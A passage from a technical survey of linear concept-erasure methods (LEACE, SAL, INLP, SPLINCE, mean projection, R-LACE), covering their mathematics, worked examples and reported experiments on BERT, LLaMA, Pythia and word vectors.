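All these edits depend on means, and a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, which deletes the difference between two Tukey medians. A Tukey median is a point chosen to maximize the smallest number of data points in any half-space containing it. The method guarantees that any linear classifier will make at least a certain number of errors, but finding the median takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The deleted direction also generally differs from the one between the class means, so the means can remain unequal and guardedness for convex losses is not ensured.

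### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Belrose and colleagues tested how much the choice of range matters inside language models. They used a procedure they call concept scrubbing, which erased part of speech at every layer of three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. An edit at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so they fitted the edits in order, each on the output of the layers already edited.

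For each model family, the researchers fitted the edits on about four million tokens of text like its training data and evaluated them on another four million. The part-of-speech tags came from the spaCy library. They applied the edits to the input of each transformer block, immediately after normalisation. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with as many dimensions as the cross-covariance rank, drawing new ones for each batch.

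They measured the damage in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The last column gives the score for predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
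| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL left all seven models worse than a predictor that ignores context. LEACE damaged each model less, though it also left three of the Pythia models worse than that predictor. Belrose and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

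In LLaMA 7B, three ways of deleting the same number of dimensions led to scores of 0.69, 1.73 and 3.24, so the number of dimensions removed does not measure how much damage an edit does.

The experiment does not isolate the cause of the differences. The SAL baseline had no constant term, so it set the deleted coordinates to zero, whereas LEACE preserves the overall mean. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing coordinates could by itself stop some models from giving valid answers, so part of SAL's damage may come from the missing constant. The random control matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 dimensions per layer, and a random 17-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 0.4% of the variance, so deleting it barely moves the points.

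### When the choice of range makes no difference

In some uses, two projections that delete the same directions are interchangeable. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, considered a linear classifier trained from scratch on the edited vectors. If two projections have the same null space, an invertible linear map converts the outputs of one into the outputs of the other, and a new classifier can absorb this map into its weights. The classifier therefore makes the same predictions after LEACE, SAL or any other projection with that null space, provided the loss has a unique minimum and training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). A projection's range matters when training includes such a penalty, or when the later layers are frozen, as in the LLaMA and Pythia test.

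Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found a case where the range made almost no difference to document search either. They wanted to stop a document's language or source from distorting searches, without using labels for these attributes. They selected 32 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They then applied LEACE, using each document's coordinates along those 32 directions as the label to erase.

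If the columns of D are the 32 directions, the cross-covariance matrix is Σ_XX D, so LEACE deletes the column space of Σ_XX D, not the directions in D. After this deletion on Swiss texts in three languages, a linear probe for language scored 0.616, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the matching document appeared among the top ten search results 91.4% of the time. Deleting the same column space orthogonally gave the same two figures. Deleting the 32 directions in D orthogonally left the probe at 0.998, because it could still predict the language from other coordinates that correlate with them.

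LEACE had to delete only two dimensions when it used the true language labels. The probe score fell further, to 0.577, and search success rose to 96.9%. Deleting more dimensions had removed less of the unwanted attribute and made the search worse. Kiepura and colleagues therefore measured the size of an edit separately, by the mean squared distance it moves the vectors. Deleting the 22 or 23 leading principal components moved the Swiss texts about as far as the LEACE edit that removed 32 dimensions.

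### Edits that lengthen vectors

An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer, but an oblique one can. In the four-point example, LEACE sends (1, 0), which has length 1, to (1, 1), which has length √2. When Belrose and colleagues first tried concept scrubbing, vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. SAL never caused this failure, but it did more damage on average.

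Their remedy mixes the two edits. Let P be the LEACE matrix and Q the SAL matrix. If the total variance after applying P exceeds the original total, they use

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

and choose α so that the total variance equals the original. Since PΣ_XZ and QΣ_XZ are both zero, P′Σ_XZ is zero too, and the mixture still guards the label. Its mean squared change is no greater than SAL's. They report that this solved the problem in practice.

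LEACE cannot increase the total variance of the data used to fit it if the calculations are exact. The part it keeps and the part it removes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the original. In the four-point example, the total variance falls from 3 to 2 even though two of the points move further from the origin. Any increase must therefore come from inputs that differ from the fitting data, or from numerical and estimation errors, which can be large when Σ_XX is nearly singular.

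*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows how much an edit must lengthen some vectors if it removes one direction and preserves another. Let u and v be unit vectors with cosine ρ between them, and suppose a linear edit keeps u unchanged and sends v to zero. The edit then sends u − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to u, which has length one. Some vectors must therefore grow by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. If u and v lie on the same line, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

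Samanta and colleagues demonstrated the last case in 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions. LEACE reduced detection of B to chance, but it also raised the mean squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044, and no choice of range could have kept A's contribution.

### Preserving a task label

The smallest change is not always the most useful one. An edit that removes gender from a representation of a CV may also weaken information about the person's profession, if the two are correlated in the data. SPLINCE, the method that Holsteg and colleagues introduced (an early version of the paper calls it SPLICE), chooses the range so as to protect a task label Y. It imposes two conditions:

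PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first guards the concept, and the second keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly as it was. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE selects the one with the smallest mean squared change. Its formula is

P = W⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

Here the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whitened directions uncorrelated with Z. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the new range. This range contains the column space of WΣ_XY and every whitened direction perpendicular to both WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY. If the columns of V span the same space as those of U, the formula reduces to LEACE.

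SPLINCE preserves the task label without removing more dimensions than LEACE or full-rank SAL, because all three have the column space of Σ_XZ as their null space. If the data do not vary in some directions, the general formula, which uses a pseudoinverse, also sends those directions to zero. This formally raises the removed rank, but with the right constant it does not alter any data point. SPLINCE requires the column spaces of WΣ_XZ and WΣ_XY to share only the origin, since an edit cannot both delete a direction and keep it.

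The four-point example shows that SPLINCE can change the representation more than LEACE does. Suppose the task label is Y = X₁ + Z, which depends partly on the concept. Its covariance with the representation is (1, 2), so the edited points must lie on the line through the origin in that direction, and SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 2x₁). The removed rank is still one, but the mean squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE, and the total variance rises from 3 to 5.

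Holsteg and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Llama models that completed sentences about people in various professions. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". For each kind of information, they estimated how much a one-unit rise in a profession's male score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where a multiplier of 1 means no effect.

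In Llama 2 7B, the multiplier for stereotypes was 3.59 before editing and between 0.79 and 0.85 after SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE. The multiplier for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 5.90 with SAL and to 12.14 with LEACE, but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. An edit can keep a covariance fixed and still change the model's behaviour, because the frozen output layer may respond differently to the edited vectors. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

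### Edits with no removed rank

Oracle LEACE, which uses each input's true label, falls outside the rank bound. Its formula is

x → x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺(z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the label's covariance matrix. For two classes of equal size, it shifts one class by δ/2 and the other by −δ/2. Because the shift depends on the label, no single matrix P describes the edit, so there is no rank of I − P to count.

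Using the label in an edit can make the concept easier for a nonlinear predictor to recover. Suppose the representation is one number, class A takes the values 0 and 1 equally often, class B takes 0 and 2 equally often, and the classes are equally common. Their means are 0.5 and 1. Oracle LEACE adds 0.25 to every member of A and subtracts 0.25 from every member of B, so both means become 0.75. But A now takes the values 0.25 and 1.25, while B takes −0.25 and 1.75. Before the edit, the value 0 could have come from either class. Afterwards, each value occurs in only one class, so a nonlinear predictor can identify the class exactly, although no linear predictor can beat a constant one on a convex loss. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained on data edited this way often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. The group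 advises against training deep networks on such data and suggests using the method on frozen models.

Free Form LEACE avoids this problem because it uses only x. EleutherAI derived it as the smallest edit among all functions of the representation, including nonlinear ones, that leave zero covariance with the label. Let f(x) = E[Z | X = x], the list of class probabilities for an input with representation x. The edit is

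x → x − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺(f(x) − E[Z]),

where Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of f(X). Since f can be nonlinear, the size and direction of the shift can vary from point to point in ways that no fixed P reproduces.

In the example with one number, Free Form LEACE leaves 0 unchanged and sends both 1 and 2 to 1.5. Each class then takes the values 0 and 1.5 equally often, so the edited number contains no information about the class. The mean squared change is 0.125. Ordinary LEACE would have to replace every value with the overall mean, 0.75, for a mean squared change of 0.6875. Oracle LEACE has a mean squared change of only 0.0625, but its edited values reveal the class. The practical difficulty with Free Form LEACE is estimating f, especially in high dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to do this if there is enough data.

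## Why iterative nullspace projection removes more dimensions

LEACE, mean projection and SAL use the class centroids to calculate which directions to delete. INLP uses the weights of a trained probe, which usually point in different directions. Each round therefore deletes only part of what it should, along with some information it should keep, so INLP needs more rounds.

### The algorithm, round by round

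INLP trains a linear probe to predict the concept label from the current vectors, then projects the vectors orthogonally onto the null space of the probe's weight matrix W. If P is the projection matrix, each edited vector Px satisfies WPx = 0, so the probe now gives every input the same scores. A new probe may still predict the label from the edited vectors, so INLP repeats these steps until a new probe does about as well as always guessing the most common class, or for a preset number of rounds.

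With two classes, the weights form a single vector w. A round applies

x → x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw)

and deletes one dimension. With k classes, W has k rows, and a round deletes the whole space they span, which can have up to k dimensions. For a least-squares probe the limit is k−1, because its rows add up to zero, as the columns of the cross-covariance matrix do. But INLP experiments often use linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. A common way to handle k classes is to train k separate SVMs, each of which distinguishes one class from all the others. Their weight vectors need not add up to zero, so a single round can delete one dimension more than the whole task requires.

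For two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues proved in 2020 that the weights from each round are perpendicular to those from earlier rounds, provided the loss is convex and gradient descent starts from zero. This is because each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training vector to the weights, and the training vectors no longer have any component along the deleted directions. Each round therefore deletes a new dimension, so n rounds delete n dimensions.

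Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to six properties of words in BERT. In every case it deleted far more than k−1 directions:

| Property | Classes (k) | k−1 | Directions INLP deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 40 | 738 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 44 | 585 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 11 | 264 |
| Named-entity label | 19 | 18 | 133 |
| Phrase beginning | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 1 | 22 |

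These totals can exceed the number of dimensions that actually disappear. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues edited the vectors that BERT computes for words hidden from it. The total for dependency labels was 820, although the vectors have only 768 dimensions. Nothing was left in the vectors, so BERT predicted 4.67% of words correctly, the same as after deleting 820 random directions.

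### Where the probe points

Take a label with two classes, coded as a single number, and let σ be its covariance with the representation. This vector is parallel to the difference between the class centroids, so it is the direction that an edit must delete. A probe that minimises squared error has the weights

w = Σ_XX⁻¹σ.

After INLP deletes w, the remaining covariance with the label is

σ − w(wᵀσ)/(wᵀw).

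This is zero only if w and σ are parallel, which requires σ to be a principal direction of the data. Whitened data always meet this condition because Σ_XX is the identity matrix. In general, the first round leaves part of σ in place, and a second probe can use it.

The two directions differ because prediction and erasure have different requirements. Suppose one coordinate contains the label plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so an edit can leave it unchanged. A good probe still gives it a nonzero weight, because subtracting it from the first coordinate cancels the noise.

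For two classes, LEACE and the first round of least-squares INLP each move all the points onto a hyperplane where the probe gives them the same score, and the two hyperplanes are parallel. INLP moves each point by the shortest route, along the probe's weight vector w, while LEACE moves it along the difference between the centroids, which brings the centroids together. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues justified the orthogonal projection by arguing that it removes what the probe captured with the least harm to distances. That is true for disabling one probe, but linear guardedness requires an edit that works against every linear probe.

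In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues later proved that one round of INLP is not optimal for linear regression. Let X be a matrix with one representation per row and y the list of labels, both centred. After deleting the single direction Xᵀy, no linear predictor can do better than predicting zero for every input. One round of INLP deletes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy instead. They concluded that INLP will eventually prevent regression from working but may delete more dimensions than necessary.

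They also showed that the same loop is optimal if partial least squares replaces ordinary regression. Partial least squares is an older statistical method that picks the unit vector along which the data have the greatest covariance with the label. That vector is parallel to Xᵀy, so the first round deletes the right direction. The 2020 paper had already noted that INLP resembles partial least squares, and had described the latter as less suited to classification. Partial least squares nevertheless gives a better direction for erasure.

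### A concept that takes one deletion or two

Jin and colleagues constructed an example in which we can calculate everything. Let S and N be independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. The label is the sign of S, and the representation is

X = (S + aN, N),

where a is a fixed number. Changing a does not add or remove information, since subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first always recovers S. Only the first coordinate has a different mean in the two classes. Deleting it leaves N, which is independent of the label, so one dimension is enough for every a.

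The covariance of X with the label is c(1, 0), where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The covariance matrix of X and its inverse are

Σ_XX = [1 + a², a; a, 1] and Σ_XX⁻¹ = [1, −a; −a, 1 + a²],

with a semicolon between rows. The least-squares weights are therefore proportional to (1, −a). This is an excellent probe, because (S + aN) − aN = S, but its direction matches (1, 0) only when a = 0.

Now set a = 1. The first round deletes (1, −1)/√2 and keeps the perpendicular direction (1, 1)/√2, along which the representation is

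(S + 2N)/√2.

This still contains S. Its covariance with the label is c/√2 and its variance is 5/2, so a linear predictor can explain a share of the label's variance equal to

R² = (c²/2)/(5/2) = 2/(5π) ≈ 0.127.

Before the edit, the share was 2/π, or about 0.637. The second round deletes (1, 1)/√2, which leaves the representation empty. INLP has removed N completely, although N was unrelated to the label.

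For other values of a, the share that remains after the first round is

R² = (2/π)a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²).

It is largest at a = 1 and approaches zero as a becomes very small or very large. Jin and colleagues proved that the exact count is one for a = 0 and two for every other a. With a finite sample or an accuracy threshold, however, a run may stop after one round because too little remains for the next probe to detect.

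The count stays the same if the regression includes a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss. The weights become proportional to (1 + λ, −a), so a large λ turns the probe towards the direction the edit should delete. At a = 1 and λ = 10, the share left after the first round falls from 0.127 to about 0.004. The number of rounds in a practical run can therefore depend on the probe's regularisation.

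### How far the count can rise

For a two-class label, we can work out how many rounds an exact least-squares probe needs. In each round, the best weights must be perpendicular to all earlier ones, so they satisfy

Σ_XX w = σ − (a combination of the earlier weights).

Multiplying both sides by Σ_XX⁻¹ shows that after n rounds INLP has deleted the space spanned by

Σ_XX⁻¹σ, Σ_XX⁻²σ, …, Σ_XX⁻ⁿσ.

It finishes when σ lies in this space. Let v be the variance of the data along a principal direction in which σ has a nonzero component. For every such v, some fixed coefficients must then satisfy

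1 = c₁/v + c₂/v² + … + cₙ/vⁿ.

This is a polynomial equation of degree n in 1/v, so at most n different variances can satisfy it. INLP therefore needs as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal directions along which σ has a component. Whitened data have only one variance, so one round is enough. If a 768-dimensional representation has 768 different variances and σ has a component along every principal direction, INLP reaches exact guardedness only after removing all 768 dimensions. Practical runs remove fewer because they stop once a probe's accuracy is close to the majority rate.

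Jin and colleagues proved a related result for labels made of several numbers. Let S and N each contain r independent normal variables, let the label be S, and let the representation again be (S + aN, N), which now has 2r dimensions. The minimum number of dimensions that must be removed is r for every a. Each round of iterative nullspace projection fits a least-squares probe with r outputs and deletes all the directions it uses. When a = 0, the first round deletes r dimensions and erases the label. For any other a, the first round leaves aS + (1 + a²)N, which still covaries with every entry of the label. The second round then deletes the other r dimensions, leaving nothing of the representation.

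They also ran a simulation in eight dimensions. An invertible matrix mixed eight independent normal variables to produce the representation, and the label consisted of two numbers that depended on two of those variables. Each round deleted only the leading direction of the probe's weight matrix. When the matrix only rotated or reflected the variables, two deletions were enough. They then tried matrices whose largest stretch was 3, 10, 100 or 1,000 times their smallest, with 50 random orientations for each ratio. All 200 runs deleted all eight dimensions.

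The count returned to two in every trial when Jin and colleagues measured angles with the data's covariance matrix, which is equivalent to whitening the data first. In whitened coordinates, a least-squares probe points along the whitened cross-covariance. Removing all of that probe's directions in one round and then unwhitening the data gives exactly the LEACE edit.

### Probes that look for the widest gap

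An SVM's weight vector also tends to point in a different direction from the difference between the class centroids. Suppose one class contains the points (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the other contains (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so an edit should delete the horizontal direction. This sends both classes to the same two points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), which removes all information about the class.

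The first coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly, with a distance of 1 from the boundary to the nearest points. An SVM instead chooses the direction (1, 1)/√2, because this increases the distance to √2. Projecting out this direction sends the first class to (0, 0) and (2, −2), and the second to (0, 0) and (−2, 2). A linear classifier can still tell two of the four points apart by class, so INLP starts a second round, which deletes the only dimension left.

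Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a general version of this result. They considered a representation with separate coordinates for the concept and for another task, where the concept coordinates alone allow perfect classification. Among classifiers that use only the concept coordinates, one has the widest gap between the classes. If the task coordinates can separate the points nearest its boundary by class, giving those coordinates some weight widens the gap, so a probe trained to maximize the gap uses them too. Logistic regression tends to do the same, because on separable data its weights converge to the widest-gap direction under mild conditions.

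The first projection then mixes the concept into the task coordinates. In the example with four points, the second coordinate changes from x₂ to (x₂ − x₁)/2. A task classifier that used only the second coordinate, and so ignored the concept, would now depend on the concept. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can make amnesic probing misleading, because a drop in the model's accuracy may come from the mixing rather than from the model's use of the concept. They also show that later rounds cannot undo the mixing and that enough rounds can reduce the whole representation to zero.

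In experiments on language inference, tweets and synthetic data, INLP removed more of the task's features as the correlation between task and concept increased. At strong correlations, the task classifier did no better than guessing. Deleting fewer dimensions does not fully solve this problem. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the difference between the gender centroids includes a profession component, and every affine edit that guards gender must also delete that component.

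Haghighatkhah and colleagues give another reason why SVM directions can work badly. When two classes are separable, only points on the outer edge of each class determine the SVM's boundary. Moving points around inside that edge can change the centroids but not the direction that INLP deletes. They illustrate this with two datasets that have the same outline and the same SVM direction. Deleting that direction makes the classes hard to separate in the first dataset, where the points fill the outline evenly, but leaves them fairly easy to separate in the second.

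### Eighteen part-of-speech tags in BERT

The figures of 360 and 17 dimensions come from an experiment in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues used the base version of BERT and sentences from English Universal Dependencies, a grammatically annotated collection. They erased 18 coarse part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers, and measured how well BERT predicted words. Each of the 20 rounds of INLP removed 18 dimensions, so INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, nearly half, without completing the erasure.

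The two methods' results also suggested that BERT relies on part of speech at different layers. INLP edits damaged word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE edits had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11. The INLP result is hard to interpret because deleting 360 dimensions may do considerable damage whatever they encode. The random control deleted only 18 dimensions, so it was a suitable comparison for LEACE but not for INLP.

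### One projection against 35 rounds

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the 2020 gender experiments on word vectors, using mean projection. With two classes of words, feminine and masculine, one projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. When they added a class of neutral words, the classifier's accuracy was 39.9% after six rounds of INLP, and INLP took 12 rounds to come close to the result of two mean projections. The original experiment had run for 35 rounds.

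The extra rounds of INLP changed the word vectors more than mean projection did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words. Mean projection changed 8 of these 120 neighbours, and 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. For 22 given names, whose neighbours are often names of the same gender, mean projection changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56.

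The experiment with 300 classifiers on biographies aimed to remove gender within each of 28 professions, because an edit can guard gender in the dataset as a whole while leaving it predictable among nurses, for example. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained the probe in each round of INLP on people from one randomly chosen profession. Guarding gender within every profession can require removing more than one dimension, because the difference between the gender centroids may point in a different direction in each profession. But there are only 28 such differences, so removing 28 dimensions is always enough.

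Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared one mean projection per profession with 300 rounds of INLP. A classifier then identified professions from BERT's vectors with 75.2% accuracy after mean projection and 74.7% after INLP. They also measured how much the classifier's success at recognising a profession differed between men and women. INLP reduced this gap by 64.3%, compared with 52.2% for mean projection. With FastText vectors, mean projection did slightly better, reducing the gap by 49.5% compared with 43.4% for INLP. Removing more dimensions therefore gave no consistent advantage.

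### Do extra rounds remove subtler traces?

One argument for the extra rounds is that a concept may leave many faint traces that a single direction cannot capture. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues argued that word vectors carry traces of gender too subtle for people to think of when choosing directions by hand. They thought INLP probably removed the direction from "she" to "he" early, then found other directions that predicted the same labels.

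Two of their results seemed to support this view. After 35 rounds of INLP, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of word similarity on the SimLex-999 test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. They found this surprising, since the projection removes information, and suggested that many word vectors contain a gender component unrelated to human judgements. INLP also made the associations in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) no longer statistically significant. This test measures whether male and female names lie closer to stereotypical words, such as those for careers or family.

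Mean projection left the SimLex correlation below 0.39, compared with 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, and it reduced the WEAT scores less than INLP did. To test whether mean projection had missed part of the concept, Haghighatkhah and colleagues added random deletions and ran each version 500 times. They made directions with more variance more likely to be drawn. Mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave an average SimLex correlation of 0.478, and 95% of the runs fell between 0.46 and 0.50, a range that includes the INLP result. Eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random deletions averaged 0.486, and 35 random deletions alone averaged 0.447.

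Most of INLP's improvement on SimLex came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could hardly predict gender any more, which also suggests that removing gender information did not cause the improvement. Haghighatkhah and colleagues concluded that it came from reducing the number of dimensions in general.

The WEAT results are more mixed. On a scale where zero means no association, 35 rounds of INLP gave scores of 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310 on three tests, and mean projection gave 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110. With 34 random deletions added, mean projection matched INLP on the first test, did slightly worse on the second, and came close to zero on the third, where INLP had reversed the association. Random deletions alone usually made the scores slightly worse, so removing gender first did matter. But these tests use only about eight words per group, and WEAT results can change with the choice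 of words.

A nonlinear classifier (a small neural network) predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after one mean projection. The difference is small, but it does not support the idea that the later rounds remove hidden traces of gender, since accuracy should then have been lower after INLP.

In theory, subtler linear traces of gender are also unlikely, because once the centroids are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant one under any convex loss, however many directions it combines. Further rounds may still help correct for errors in estimating the centroids, or prevent linear prediction of gender within subgroups. The later directions could serve either purpose without being additional ways of encoding gender.

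### Amnesic probing with fewer deletions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the original amnesic-probing experiments on BERT. INLP used 779 directions to erase dependency labels, 765 for fine part-of-speech tags and 240 for coarse part-of-speech tags. Mean projection and LEACE used 41, 45 and 12, one for each class. These span at most 40, 44 and 11 dimensions, because the differences between each class mean and the mean of the rest are linearly dependent.

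For each method, a control deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT then predicted correctly.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
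| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For dependency labels and fine tags, the two properties with the most classes, INLP lowered accuracy less than its random control did, so the drop provides no evidence that BERT uses those properties. With mean projection and LEACE, the random deletions had almost no effect, while erasing each of the three properties lowered accuracy, including the two whose effects INLP did not reveal.

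Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For dependency labels, accuracy reached 87.1% after INLP, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. Because restoring the labels did not fully restore accuracy after INLP, INLP had probably removed other useful information. For coarse tags, where INLP had deleted the fewest directions, accuracy recovered to between 96.6% and 96.8% with all three methods.

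INLP again used more directions than the number of dimensions it removed. The matrix of test vectors had rank 739 before editing. Projecting out 779 directions for dependency labels lowered the rank by 629, and projecting out 240 for coarse tags lowered it by 198. When mean projection erased coarse tags, the computed rank rose by 17. A projection cannot increase a matrix's rank, so the increase probably reflects the calculation's numerical tolerance.

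The main results come from single runs, and INLP varied considerably between studies. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove 585 directions for fine part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for the random control. In the newer study, INLP removed 765 directions and accuracy was 14.6%, compared with 4.9% for the random control. The two INLP results therefore supported opposite conclusions about whether BERT uses fine part-of-speech information.

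The random controls for mean projection and LEACE, like the one in the LLaMA and Pythia test, do not match the size of the targeted edit. After the random deletions, the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors was at least 0.96, where 1 means no change in direction. It was 0.80 to 0.91 after mean projection and 0.89 to 0.95 after LEACE. Some of the difference in word prediction may therefore arise because the targeted edits move the vectors further. A stricter control would delete random directions until the vectors had moved as far as they do in the targeted edit.

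## What adversarial erasure finds when the rank is fixed in advance

The number of dimensions that INLP deletes depends on how many rounds it takes for its probes to fail. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues instead fixed the number in advance and searched for the projection that makes the best possible probe perform as badly as possible. In 2022, their method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), erased two-class labels by deleting one dimension. A year later, *LEACE* proved that one dimension is always enough for such labels.

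### A game between a projection and a probe

The search is a game with two players. The first picks an orthogonal projection P that deletes K dimensions. The second sees P and picks the linear probe θ that best predicts the label from the projected vectors. The first player wants the resulting loss to be as high as possible:

max over P of min over θ of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here yₙ is the label of input n, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over all inputs. The user sets K, which need not depend on the number of classes k.

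The projection must be chosen before the probe. If the probe were chosen first, the projection could defeat any two-class probe by deleting the one direction that probe uses, but this would not show which direction to delete to defeat every probe. The original 2022 paper wrote the game in this reversed order, and a corrected version from November 2024 puts the projection first.

For linear regression with K = 1, the game has an exact solution. Let X hold one representation per row and let y list the labels, both centred. The squared error of a probe after the projection is

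‖y − XPθ‖² = ‖y‖² − 2(PXᵀy)ᵀθ + ‖XPθ‖².

The second player can always choose θ = 0, so no projection can force the error above ‖y‖². A projection that deletes the direction Xᵀy reaches this limit, because the middle term disappears and the last term is never negative. The solution is therefore

P = I − Xᵀy yᵀX/(yᵀXXᵀy).

If a projection leaves any part of Xᵀy in place, moving θ slightly in the direction PXᵀy lowers the error. So when K = 1, the solution is unique unless Xᵀy is already zero.

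Xᵀy is the covariance between the representation and the label multiplied by the number of inputs, so with two classes the solution is mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues found no formula for the solution with logistic regression. But equal centroids guarantee linear guardedness, so mean projection is a solution there too if the probe includes a constant term. R-LACE therefore uses gradient steps to search for a direction that one can calculate by subtracting one class mean from the other.

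If the user chooses a larger K than necessary, the loss does not determine which extra directions the projection deletes. Suppose the representation has three dimensions and the centroids of two classes differ only in the first coordinate. With K = 2, the projection must delete the first coordinate, but the second direction it deletes can be any direction in the plane of the other two. All these projections give the same loss, even though some do more damage than others. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise choosing the smallest K that maximises the loss. If K is smaller than the cross-covariance rank, no projection can guard the label, and the best one only limits how well a probe can do.

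### How R-LACE searches

Orthogonal projections are awkward to optimise over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. In the plane, averaging the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes gives a matrix that halves both coordinates. R-LACE allows such averages during the search. The weighted averages of projections with a given rank form their convex hull, called the Fantope. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to that rank.

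The algorithm alternates between two updates. With P fixed, it takes a gradient step on θ to lower the loss. With θ fixed, it takes a gradient step on P to raise the loss. This second step usually moves P out of the Fantope, so the algorithm then replaces P with the nearest matrix inside it.

*Fantope Projection and Selection* (Vu, Cho and colleagues) gives the formula for this replacement. It subtracts the same number from every eigenvalue, then raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The number is chosen so that the final eigenvalues add up to the required total. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4 and the total must be 2, subtracting 0.2 gives 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and lowering 1.1 to 1 brings the total to 2. At the end of the search, R-LACE rounds the matrix to a true projection.

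The original paper argued that allowing averages of projections makes the game convex–concave, meaning that the loss is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising player. The corrected version withdraws this claim. The prediction θᵀPx is linear in P, so a convex loss is also convex in P, but the maximising player needs it to be concave. The alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge, and they can settle on a suboptimal projection.

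In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues partly made up for this by checking the projection during training. In the word-vector runs, they froze the projection after every 1,000 batches, trained a classifier until it stopped improving, and recorded its loss. They kept the projection with the highest loss.

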